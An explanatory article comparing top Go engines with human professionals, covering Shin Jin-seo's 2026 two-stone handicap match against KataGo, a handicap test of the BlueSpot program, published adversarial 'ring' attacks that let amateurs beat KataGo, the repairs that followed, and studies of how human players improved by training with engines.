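Frequent draws make it hard to tell how far chess engines are ahead of people. The gap should be easier to measure in Go, because the half point in komi rules out draws and handicap stones give a finer scale of head starts than chess pieces do. But the results of two events in 2026 differed widely. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, won a match against a leading engine after receiving a two-stone handicap, while lower-ranked professionals in another event needed four or five stones.

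Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. They capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The winning margin is counted in points, which shows how close the loser came.

### From nine stones to none

In 2008, the program MoGo, given a nine-stone head start, made news by beating a professional Go player. GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI* reports that MoGo ran on 800 processors and won by 1.5 points at the American Go Congress. Its opponent was a professional 8 dan, one grade below the highest.

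Seven years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo needed no handicap. It had learned from human games and then from games against itself. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the best players of his generation, 4–1. Around New Year 2017, it won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without a loss. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

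The two matches alone leave some doubt, because Lee and Ke won one of eight games between them, and players as strong as AlphaGo would do that badly about 3.5% of the time. The 60 online games are much stronger evidence. If AlphaGo had lost one game in twenty on average, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning them all. A score of 95% corresponds to a lead of about 510 rating points, so AlphaGo was probably at least that far ahead in fast games. The match with Ke showed that the top-ranked player could not beat it at a long time limit either, so May 2017 is the latest reasonable date for the crossover.

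The change took much longer in chess. World champions were still drawing matches with the leading programs six years after Deep Blue's win, and the last of the main even-game matches was in 2006. In Go, only 14 months separated AlphaGo's win over Lee from its win over Ke. The rules explain part of the difference. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent still draws about one game in seven, while a Go player with the same deficit loses 91 games out of 100. AlphaGo also improved very quickly between the two matches. DeepMind then retired it, so nobody knows whether a challenger with time to study it could have won a game.

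Programs went from needing nine stones to needing none in under eight years, a gain of more than one stone a year. If they had kept gaining on humans at that rate, the best human players would have needed about twelve stones by 2026. This estimate is rough because it starts from MoGo's single win, but the handicap games since 2017 suggest a much smaller lead.

### FineArt's two-stone games

Many of these games were against FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent. In August 2026 the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer who follows the games. Morse says that any professional can challenge FineArt on the Fox Go server with a two-stone handicap and one minute per move. FineArt wins about 90% of the games, slightly fewer against the best players and slightly more against average professionals. When humans win, they usually win by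 half a point or 1.5 points, and occasionally by 3.5.

These figures are one observer's estimates, and the games are casual. A player who scores 10% is about 380 rating points short of an even result, so these professionals would need more than two stones to win half their games at a minute per move. KataGo, an open-source engine that many professionals train with, has a similar record. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones and won a fair number of games when giving three or four stones.

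### The terms of the match in Seoul

Shin, who was 26, played three games against KataGo in a Seoul television studio on July 17, 19 and 21, 2026. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* says the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) organized the match for the tenth anniversary of Lee's match with AlphaGo. Shin had five hours per game, and 30 seconds per move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

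KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards linked by the Go website Tygem. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that with this setup it could evaluate up to 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. Shin earned 50 million won (about $33,000) per game, and the same again for each win. Two wins also earned him a luxury car. The match gave him far more time and money than a casual game on a server.

Shin started with two stones on the board, and White received half a point to prevent a draw. The broadcast evaluated this start at 18.5 points. Calculating from komi gives a similar value of 19 points, which is one and a half moves at 13 points each, minus White's half point.

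The broadcast also gave Shin a 99% chance of winning from the start. That was an engine's estimate for a game in which both sides play at its own level, so it did not predict how a human would do. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success, and that some analysts thought he might need six stones.

Shin chose the handicap himself. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought he could not win an even game but would have the advantage with three stones. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that at a press conference before the match, he put his chances of winning below 10% if the game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if it reached the endgame, when the main territories are settled and only their edges remain open.

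Shin Jin-seo had prepared by playing an engine of similar strength. He told the press conference that at first he could not win any games with a two-stone handicap, but that he began winning more as he prepared. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says he had never beaten such an engine in practice, but the press conference account is more reliable because it quotes him directly.

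### A loss and two wins

On its second move of the first game, KataGo approached Shin's stone in the upper-right corner from three spaces away, a move that people rarely play. Shin thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, but told Son that it made a month of preparation useless. Morse reports that Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him. He responded too cautiously, then felt he had to make up for it by fighting.

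Around move 103, Shin tried to separate White's stones in the center from those on the lower side, and KataGo led in the evaluation for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower-right corner. Shin resigned after 245 moves, when he trailed by 28.8 points in the evaluation. He still had 1 hour and 51 minutes on his clock, so he did not resign because of time trouble.

In the second game, Shin reduced the area in which he could go wrong. After KataGo invaded his lower-right corner, he entered the flying knife, one of the longest joseki (standard sequences of moves in a corner). He could have ended it more simply, but chose a complicated version he had memorized. By move 53, the sequence had settled about a quarter of the board, and the moves had taken only about five minutes.

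Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo chose this opening. International Business Times and Kyunghyang Shinmun say Shin steered the game into it, which fits his plan better. Morse points out that Shin had learned the correct replies from KataGo's own analysis. He could therefore play through the hardest fighting of the opening almost without calculating, and KataGo had less of the board left to catch up on.

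He then broke his rule against fighting and cut White's central group in two. He first checked his clock to see that he had time to calculate, and said afterwards that he would not have cut if he had been short of time. Korea JoongAng Daily dates the cut to move 102 and Kyunghyang Shinmun to move 160. Move 160 is more likely, because International Business Times also places the cut after move 150. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% during the fight, but he stayed ahead and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and almost five hours.

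Shin took nearly the opposite approach to the opening in the third game. KataGo began in a different kind of corner position, and Shin had a reply that had worked well in practice. Instead, he thought for 2 minutes and 25 seconds and played his first stone somewhere else. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* quotes him as saying that he wanted to take a new path. He said that KataGo probably knew the resulting positions and he didn't, but that he liked his position after the opening.

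From there Shin kept the game quiet. Park Jung-sang, the professional who commentated on the game, noticed that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right because it left fewer complications. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* reports that by about move 80 he had built a huge area from the upper side to the center. He continued to count the score because his evaluation had fallen from 99% in both earlier games. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

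Memorization doesn't explain both wins. Memorized moves settled a quarter of the board in the second game, but in the third Shin almost immediately left the line he knew. In both games he was willing to give up some of his lead for a position with fewer ways to lose the rest. He also did not exploit the blind spot that had let amateurs beat the best Go programs. Morse says KataGo's developers have largely patched it.

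### How many points Shin gave back

If Shin started the second game 18.5 points ahead and won by 4.5, he lost 14 points of his lead. He played 145 of the 290 moves, so he lost about 0.1 points per move on average.

| Game | Moves by Shin | Final margin | Points given back | Per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 28.8 behind when he resigned | 47.3 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 145 | 4.5 ahead | 14 | 0.10 |
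| 3 | 110 | 11.5 ahead | 7 | 0.06 |

A player with an 18.5-point head start who makes 120 moves can lose an average of 0.15 points per move and still finish level. Shin stayed within that limit in the two games he won. In the second game, about 26 of his moves were from the memorized opening. If he lost no points on those, he lost about 0.12 points on each of the others, almost twice his rate in the third game.

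The calculation assumes that the starting value is right, but estimates of what two stones are worth range from about 17 points in the Chinese press to the 21.5 that antti obtained from KataGo, so the totals could be up to three points too low or one and a half too high. The totals are also net of KataGo's own mistakes. If it lost two points that way in the third game, Shin must have lost nine to finish seven below his start. Shin also gave up some points deliberately to simplify the game, whereas a player who needed them would have kept them and accepted more risk.

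Shin's average loss per move across the match is misleading because of the first game. He gave back 68 points over his 377 moves, or 0.18 per move, which is more than a two-stone handicap allows for, yet he won two games out of three. Most of the excess came after the first game had turned against him. A player who is behind has to take chances, and losing by 29 points is no worse for the result than losing by 5.

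Shin's win in the third game doesn't show that he could nearly match the AI without a handicap. If he gave back seven points in an even game, he would lose by about seven. Morse observes that, going by the numbers, the game would be close if Shin merely moved first and White received no komi, but adds that he doesn't really believe it. Shin told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he won the third game by protecting his lead, which would hardly work in an even game. He would have to return to his usual fighting style to create chances, and he estimated his chance of winning that way at below 10% even with two stones.

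Morse explains the lost points differently. He thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in all three games, but was less accurate at judging which of the resulting positions was better. A player might see three ways to stay ahead, by 7, 8 or 9 points, and be unable to tell which was which. Someone who repeatedly faced such choices would steadily lose a fraction of a point per move, much as Shin did in the second and third games. This explanation fits the first game less well, because a miscalculation in the lower right helped decide it.

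### KataGo's handicap setting

The version of KataGo that Shin faced may not have been set up to play handicap games as strongly as it could. KataGo has a setting for such games, called the playout doubling advantage. In some of its training games, one side examined more positions per move than the other. Morse gives the example of 800 against 50, a ratio of 16, or four doublings. From these games, KataGo learned which moves work against a shallower search and how to defend against a deeper one. With the setting on, it plays as if it had the deeper search, and the assumed advantage grows with the handicap. It then favors aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer wrongly.

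Without the setting, KataGo evaluates moves as if both sides searched equally well. Like an ordinary chess engine that starts a piece down, it therefore gives little preference to moves that a person would find difficult. It also considers the expected margin in points, so it can keep reducing a deficit with solid moves and still lose. This matches Shin's impression that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind.

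Morse says that the setting was off and that KataGo did not ponder (calculate during Shin's turns). The second claim has independent support in Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), which was published before the third game and reports that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. KataGo's installation text, reproduced in *KataGo 22946962 playouts*, describes pondering as an option that makes KataGo play faster or better, and it is off by default.

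Pondering during Shin's turns could have given KataGo much more time to calculate. In the first game, Shin used 3 hours and 9 minutes for 122 moves, or 93 seconds per move. Adding those 93 seconds to KataGo's own 20 would have allowed between five and six times as much calculation, or two and a half doublings. The real gain would have been smaller, because KataGo would have wasted some of that time on replies Shin didn't choose.

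Morse is the only source for the claim that KataGo's handicap setting was off. He talked to David Wu, KataGo's creator, during the match, and says the sponsors afterwards proposed turning the setting on the following year. However, he first believed it was on, because of KataGo's second move in the first game. KataGo's search has a small random element, but Morse considers that move astonishingly unlikely without the setting. Viewers running KataGo at home with more thinking time also got different moves in the second game. Morse is probably right, but the second move in the first game remains unexplained.

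If he is right, the opening of the second game may also have a different explanation. Morse says KataGo went into the long joseki because a human should find it difficult. With the setting off, KataGo would have calculated as if Shin made no more mistakes than it did, and it may simply have rated the moves as best. In either case, its calculations did not account for what a particular opponent might have memorized.

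### The BlueSpot test

Three months earlier, an event in Seoul had suggested a much larger gap. Code Name: BlueSpot's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026), a press release from the organizers, announced seven games on April 14 between professionals and GreenSpot, a test version of a new program called BlueSpot. GreenSpot ran on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Each professional played once, with five minutes of main time followed by three 30-second periods. During these periods, a player has 30 seconds for each move and loses a period by going over.

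The organizers kept the players' names secret, saying only that they ranked between 313th and 446th on the Go Ratings list or, if they were not on it, between 116th and 183rd on the Korean list. Each player received two million won, about $1,300, and a bonus for winning that grew as the handicap shrank. A win at five stones earned another two million won, and a win at four stones earned another four million. White received no komi.

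The results come from *Code Name* (2026), a discussion on the forum Life in 19x19. Professionals won both games at six stones, one of three at five stones and the only game at four stones. One professional lost on time at three stones.

The handicap went down by one stone after a human win and up by one after a loss. Only one order of games fits both this rule and the results:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
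|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Winner | GreenSpot | human | GreenSpot | human | human | human | GreenSpot (on time) |

This kind of test tends to settle around the handicap at which both sides win equally often, which here seems to be about four or five stones. One game per player is too few for a more precise estimate. The loss on time is weak evidence that three stones were too few, and if that game is excluded, the humans won their last three games.

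The quality of the human play is uncertain too. A participant in the discussion mentions a post elsewhere that doubted how well the anonymous professionals played. Without names, readers can't compare the seven games with the players' usual results. An official referee checked the players' identities, though, and inspected the program's computer.

### Why the two results differ

By antti's estimates, four or five stones are worth about 50 to 65 points, which is about 30 to 45 more than Shin received. Over 120 moves, a player with that head start can lose 0.4 to 0.5 points per move and still break even. Shin lost points at nearly that rate in his first game.

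| | FineArt on Fox | GreenSpot | KataGo in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | professionals of all levels | seven, ranked about 313th to 446th | world number one |
| Human's time | 1 minute per move | 5 minutes, then 30 seconds per move | 5 hours, then 30 seconds per move |
| Handicap | 2 stones | 3 to 6 stones | 2 stones |
| Human score | about 10% | 4 out of 7 | 2 out of 3 |

The opponents' strength probably accounts for part of the difference. In Morse's figures, FineArt scores only slightly better against average professionals than against the best, but a small gap in scores can mean a substantial difference in performance. A program that scores 95% against one group and 88% against another performs about 165 rating points better against the first. Still, at a minute per move, even the best professionals seem to need more than two stones.

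Thinking time also favored Shin, though by less than comparing five hours with five minutes suggests. He averaged 93 seconds per move in his first game, about three times what GreenSpot's opponents could sustain. More importantly, he could spend several minutes on a single decision, and he said the cut in the second game depended on this. Extra time helped the humans in chess odds games for the same reason.

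Shin had also spent months studying his opponent, knowing throughout that he would receive two stones. The professionals in April faced a new program and learned the starting handicap only on the day. Shin's fee was 25 times theirs.

GreenSpot may also have been better than KataGo at giving a handicap. According to the press release, the best moves in self-play are not necessarily the best against people who make human mistakes. One forum participant wondered whether the developers had trained the program to choose inferior moves that complicate the game. Leela's developers had done something similar for chess, which let Leela give much larger odds. The organizers hadn't disclosed their method, so this remains a guess. If it is correct, GreenSpot might be able to give humans more stones than KataGo can, while being no better in an even game.

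Luck could also explain some of the difference. Winning two games out of three is compatible with anything from a 9% to a 99% chance of winning each game. If Shin's chance had been 10%, as it is for professionals against FineArt, he would have won at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. So his chances were probably better than theirs, but his score doesn't show that two stones make the match even. He told The Korea Times that he couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently at that handicap.

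Both figures can be right, because two stones is for a well-prepared Shin with hours to think, and four or five is for much lower-ranked players in fast games. Even the larger figure means that programs have gained less than half a stone a year against human players since 2016, compared with more than one a year before then. Human players have improved by studying with engines, and programs can't improve beyond perfect play. Park thinks even three stones would have been difficult without the past ten years of training with AI.

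### Planned matches

Morse heard at the US Go Congress that the sponsors of Shin's match want to hold one every year with whoever is ranked first. They have discussed keeping the two-stone handicap next time, but letting KataGo ponder and turning on its handicap setting. If Shin plays again at the same time limit, the result would show how much the easier settings helped him in 2026, although three games would be enough to detect only a large effect.

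In January, BlueSpot's organizers had already announced a main event. Code Name: BlueSpot's *BlueSpot AI Revealed Decade After AlphaGo* (2026) describes a planned series in which top professionals would play the program with an adjustable handicap. No results were public by early October 2026. If top professionals also need four or five stones, the modest ranking of the players in April can't be the main reason for the difference.

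## The blind spot that let amateurs beat the best Go programs

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone head start and careful play, without exploiting any known fault in the program. Four years earlier, Kellin Pelrine had beaten KataGo with no head start, using a method that a computer had found. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Pelrine, a member of the research team, as an amateur. The method worked so well that he could give a strong version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

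The method came from an attempt to find KataGo's weaknesses automatically. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The first version of their paper, from 2022, described an attack that depended on a scoring rule. Later versions added one that wins by capturing stones and works under any rules.

### Training a program against KataGo

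KataGo learned by playing itself, while the attacking program learned by playing a copy of KataGo that could not adapt to it. The researchers trained the attacker only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on any position the attacker was considering, which anyone can do because KataGo is open source.

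The attacker started from random play and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it trained first against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. After it reached the strongest network of the time, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead (unable to escape capture if play continued) and remove them. The computer rules in these games mostly skipped this step, so a dead stone in the opponent's area could stop the opponent from scoring that area. The attacker took one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo got no points for the areas that still contained enemy stones.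 After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by about 86.

Under human scoring, KataGo would have won these games easily. The researchers reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was set to use them, so it should have captured the stray stones before passing. Passing early was therefore a mistake, though one that matters little for strong play. Without search, KataGo's network plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe, and the attacker beat it in 99.9% of games. Once KataGo examined 32 positions per move, the attack stopped working. The researchers also added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

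### The ring attack

The researchers then trained another attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. Training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics card, or about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. The attack also worked after they removed the rule. The attacker examined 600 positions per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
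|---|---|---|
| none (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. In its match with Shin, it could examine up to about 26,000 positions per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last figure in the table comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate against KataGo could be from 58% to 84%, but even at 58%, KataGo would lose most games at a setting far beyond normal use.

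The attack exploits an error KataGo makes in judging whether a group of stones is safe. The attacker first places a few stones in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds them so that they look dead, and its own stones join into a closed ring around them. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by connecting it to other stones or by capturing some of the stones around it, but its network rates the ring as safe, so it plays elsewhere. When the ring can no longer escape, the attacker fills the empty points next to it, called its liberties, and captures it.

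In one game that the team's Go expert analyzed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began the small inner group on move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought a player with a few months' experience might have found that move.

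KataGo's network typically estimates its winning chance at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. By then the loss is too large to make up. Each point that changes hands moves the margin by two, so losing a ring of 40 stones would shift the margin by at least 80 points.

More search helped KataGo avoid the traps, but it did not remove the weakness. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 50,000 visits it found a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 in eight. These positions came from games against an earlier version of the attacker. The final version had trained against deeper search, and KataGo had to look further ahead to see its traps, because the average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture had grown from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The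 researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

Chess players once beat engines by making the important events happen further ahead than the engines could search. The ring attack does this too, but the network's faulty evaluation probably makes the problem worse. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends little time on moves that would defend it.

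### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has proposed the leading explanation. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in layers, mainly by combining information from neighboring points. To evaluate a long group, it has to pass information about the group's liberties along the stones. In a ring, this information can travel all the way around and return to where it started. Wu suggests that the network doesn't detect that it has already counted those liberties and counts them again. It might then treat a ring with three liberties as if it had six or nine, and rate it as safe.

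Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself causes the error. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score, the best move or which groups could survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, a few sets of values in the 26th layer differed across the whole board between the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same values changed in versions of KataGo trained on ring positions. When the ring already had a gap elsewhere, moving a stone had no such effect.

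These tests are good evidence that the network reacts to closed rings themselves, but weaker evidence for Wu's explanation, because none of them shows the network counting a liberty twice. The researchers also caution that the error may begin before the 26th layer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolutional networks caused the blind spot. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program was weaker than KataGo at the same number of visits, but they estimate that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. After further training against this program, the ring attacker won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against the program,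 won 2.5% of games when it used 512 visits.

So the error doesn't require a convolutional network. A transformer could still learn to judge groups by passing information from stone to stone, and then a version of Wu's explanation would apply to both architectures. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likelier cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. Closed rings are rare in normal games. If both copies of a program rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the training games seldom contain the capture that would correct the error. This would explain why several independently developed programs share the weakness, but the researchers did not test it by training a program another way.

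### How people used the attack

Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying records of the attacker's games, then used it without computer help. He beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, each of which examined 100,000 positions per move. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo and the strongest program available there. That record suggests a true win rate of at least 68%.

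Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine stones. According to antti's estimates, nine stones are worth about 122 points, so he gave the program more than six times the head start that Shin received. To overcome it, he had to take at least 61 points of the board from the program, which is possible only by capturing a very large group of stones.

People used the attack more flexibly than the program that discovered it. Without further training, the attacking program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another very strong program. Other players have since reproduced the attack by hand against both programs, and against FineArt, which beats most professionals even when it gives them a two-stone handicap. In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player suggests that the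 attacking program had memorized particular sequences for building the ring. Those sequences might fail if another program replied differently, whereas a person who understood the idea could find another way.

A computer found the reliable method of attack. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it for study, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. They list ring-shaped groups among the known weaknesses of Go programs, but say nobody knew how to produce one consistently. Pelrine's wins show that a person can carry out the attack alone, but not that people would have discovered it without a computer.

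The title of one explainer of the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, goes too far if "superhuman" means winning ordinary games, since the best human players still can't match KataGo without a handicap. But anyone who claimed in 2022 that no human could beat KataGo was wrong, because a player who knew how to build a ring could do it, even though the program was already stronger than humans who simply tried to play well.

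### How a novice can beat the program that beats KataGo

The attacking program is a weak Go player. The researchers ran it for a month on the Go server KGS, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Tony Wang, also a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The program was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its human opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack also worked poorly against other versions of KataGo it had not trained on.

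The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the attacker. Mathematicians call such a relation nontransitive, and rock–paper–scissors is the standard example. No set of ratings can describe it. To account for the attacker's 97% score at 4,096 visits, its rating would have to be about 620 points higher than KataGo's:

400 · log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620.

KataGo's rating would have to be far above a novice's, and the novice's above the attacker's. Three numbers can't satisfy

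attacker > KataGo > novice > attacker.

The attacker can beat KataGo and still lose to a novice because it gives up most of the board to surround the ring. A novice who notices the threat defends the ring and keeps the lead. The same novice loses to KataGo in an ordinary game because they don't know how to build such a trap.

At one stage of the attacker's training, it consistently beat newer versions of KataGo playing without search but increasingly lost to an early, much weaker version. The early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The team's Go expert found no sign that it detected the trap in advance. The newer versions played more efficiently and so lacked this accidental protection.

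Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had expected such cycles to become rarer among stronger players in games like Go. Their result suggests that playing very well against most opponents doesn't guarantee that cycles become rarer. Pelrine's games point to another cycle, since he beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a professional would presumably beat Pelrine.

### Repairs and new attacks

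In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. He picked them by hand from the attacker's games and added variations in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 400 games against KataGo with search.

The researchers then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired program. The attacker learned to build the ring along the side of the board instead of in a corner, and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the old KataGo at that setting fell from 97% to 56%. So Wu's positions had taught KataGo to handle the rings it had seen, but not rings in general.

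Tseng and colleagues then tested newer versions of KataGo. By that time, its developers had raised the share of training games that started from special positions to a few tenths of a percent, partly by adding rings that online players had found. New attackers still beat it, and one that trained with only 6% of KataGo's computing won without using a ring.

This "gift" attack exploits a rule that forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the attacker captures them. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rule forbids that move, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Giving away the stones would not have helped it even without the rule.

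In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that built a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also tried a more systematic defense. They started with the 2022 KataGo network, trained it against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of the defender's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. This share was far larger than in KataGo's official training because the researchers were willing to sacrifice some general strength.

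The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each new attacker at 256 visits, and it stayed strong against the older ones. However, the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computing as the defender. A separate attacker, which had never faced the intermediate versions, won most games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much computing as the defender.

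| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring on the side | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring on the side | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
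| After nine rounds | separate attacker, ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | separate attacker, ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The fall from 81% to 4% shows that the nine rounds of training had some effect. Against the original KataGo, an attack that worked at low visit counts soon worked at high ones too, but this attacker stopped improving. The repeated training seems to have left some errors that a moderate search can correct and others that it cannot.

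All nine attackers in the series used rings, which differed in size, position and the small group inside. To a human player, these differences are slight and hardly affect how hard the ring is to defend. The network had to learn many of them separately, which suggests it still had not learned that a ring, like any other group, has a limited number of liberties. Pelrine could also reproduce attacks by hand against the retrained KataGo and the vision transformer.

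### Whether the blind spot is closed

Nate Morse, the Go teacher who followed Shin's match, thinks that KataGo's developers have largely fixed the ring attack. In his interview with Lantz, he says that to fix weaknesses like this, players look for positions that KataGo misreads and report them in an online group, and the developers train KataGo on them.

Such repairs have worked before. Go programs used to misjudge ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and Wu solved this by adding separate code that identifies working ladders for KataGo's network. KataGo also misplayed some variations of the flying knife, the long opening that Shin had memorized for his second game, until Wu added a large collection of them to its training. In both cases people could describe the problem fairly completely.

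Rings have been harder to fix because a new variant can defeat a network that handles all the old ones. Morse's view is correct about the original attack, which stopped working within months. But it conflicts with the results on rings in general up to May 2024, when each repaired version that the researchers attacked lost to a new variant. Those results don't show what would have happened in Seoul two years later, because KataGo had more time to train on such positions. Shin had a strong financial reason to use the attack if it still worked. His decision not to use it is only weak evidence that it had stopped working, since he may never have practiced it or may not have wanted to win that way.

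The repairs may be enough to stop most human players. Somebody who knows only the published attacks would have to find a variant that KataGo has not yet trained against, and finding one systematically takes hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated, from the progress of their 2023 attacker, that a win rate above 90% against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, more than four times the compute used for the original attack. But once a research team's computer has found a new variant, a player working with the team can learn it from a few recorded games.

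KataGo also makes mistakes, though much smaller ones, in positions that nobody designed as a trap. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested a 2023 network on endgames for which another program could calculate perfect play. Starting from positions won by half a point, KataGo with 500 visits kept the win in 90.8% of games in one set and in all games in another. On some of the harder puzzles, more search made its choices worse. In one, it found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing move after a longer one. These errors matter only in very close games, whereas the ring attack can overturn a lead of more than a hundred points.

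Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But finding those attacks takes a lot of computing. Over their nine rounds, the attackers needed 18 times as much as the defenders. They suggest looking for ways to generate attacks that need less computing, training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack. Every attacker in these experiments had unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed, and the last option would remove that advantage.

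## What human players learned from the programs

Kellin Pelrine studied a computer's games to learn how to beat KataGo, but most players study with programs to play better against other people. If they improve, the gap between humans and machines grows more slowly than the engine rating lists imply.

Researchers have measured this progress by using strong engines to score the moves people played, which puts players from different decades on one scale. Ratings are a poor measure because they compare players with one another, so if everyone improves equally, nobody's rating changes.

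### Professional Go players after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research suggested that people learned from programs mainly in that part. For every position, KataGo chose a move of its own and estimated the winning chances after its move and after the human's. The quality of the human's move is

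100% − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human's move).

If KataGo's move leads to a 52% chance of winning and the human's to 49%, the human's move scores 97%.

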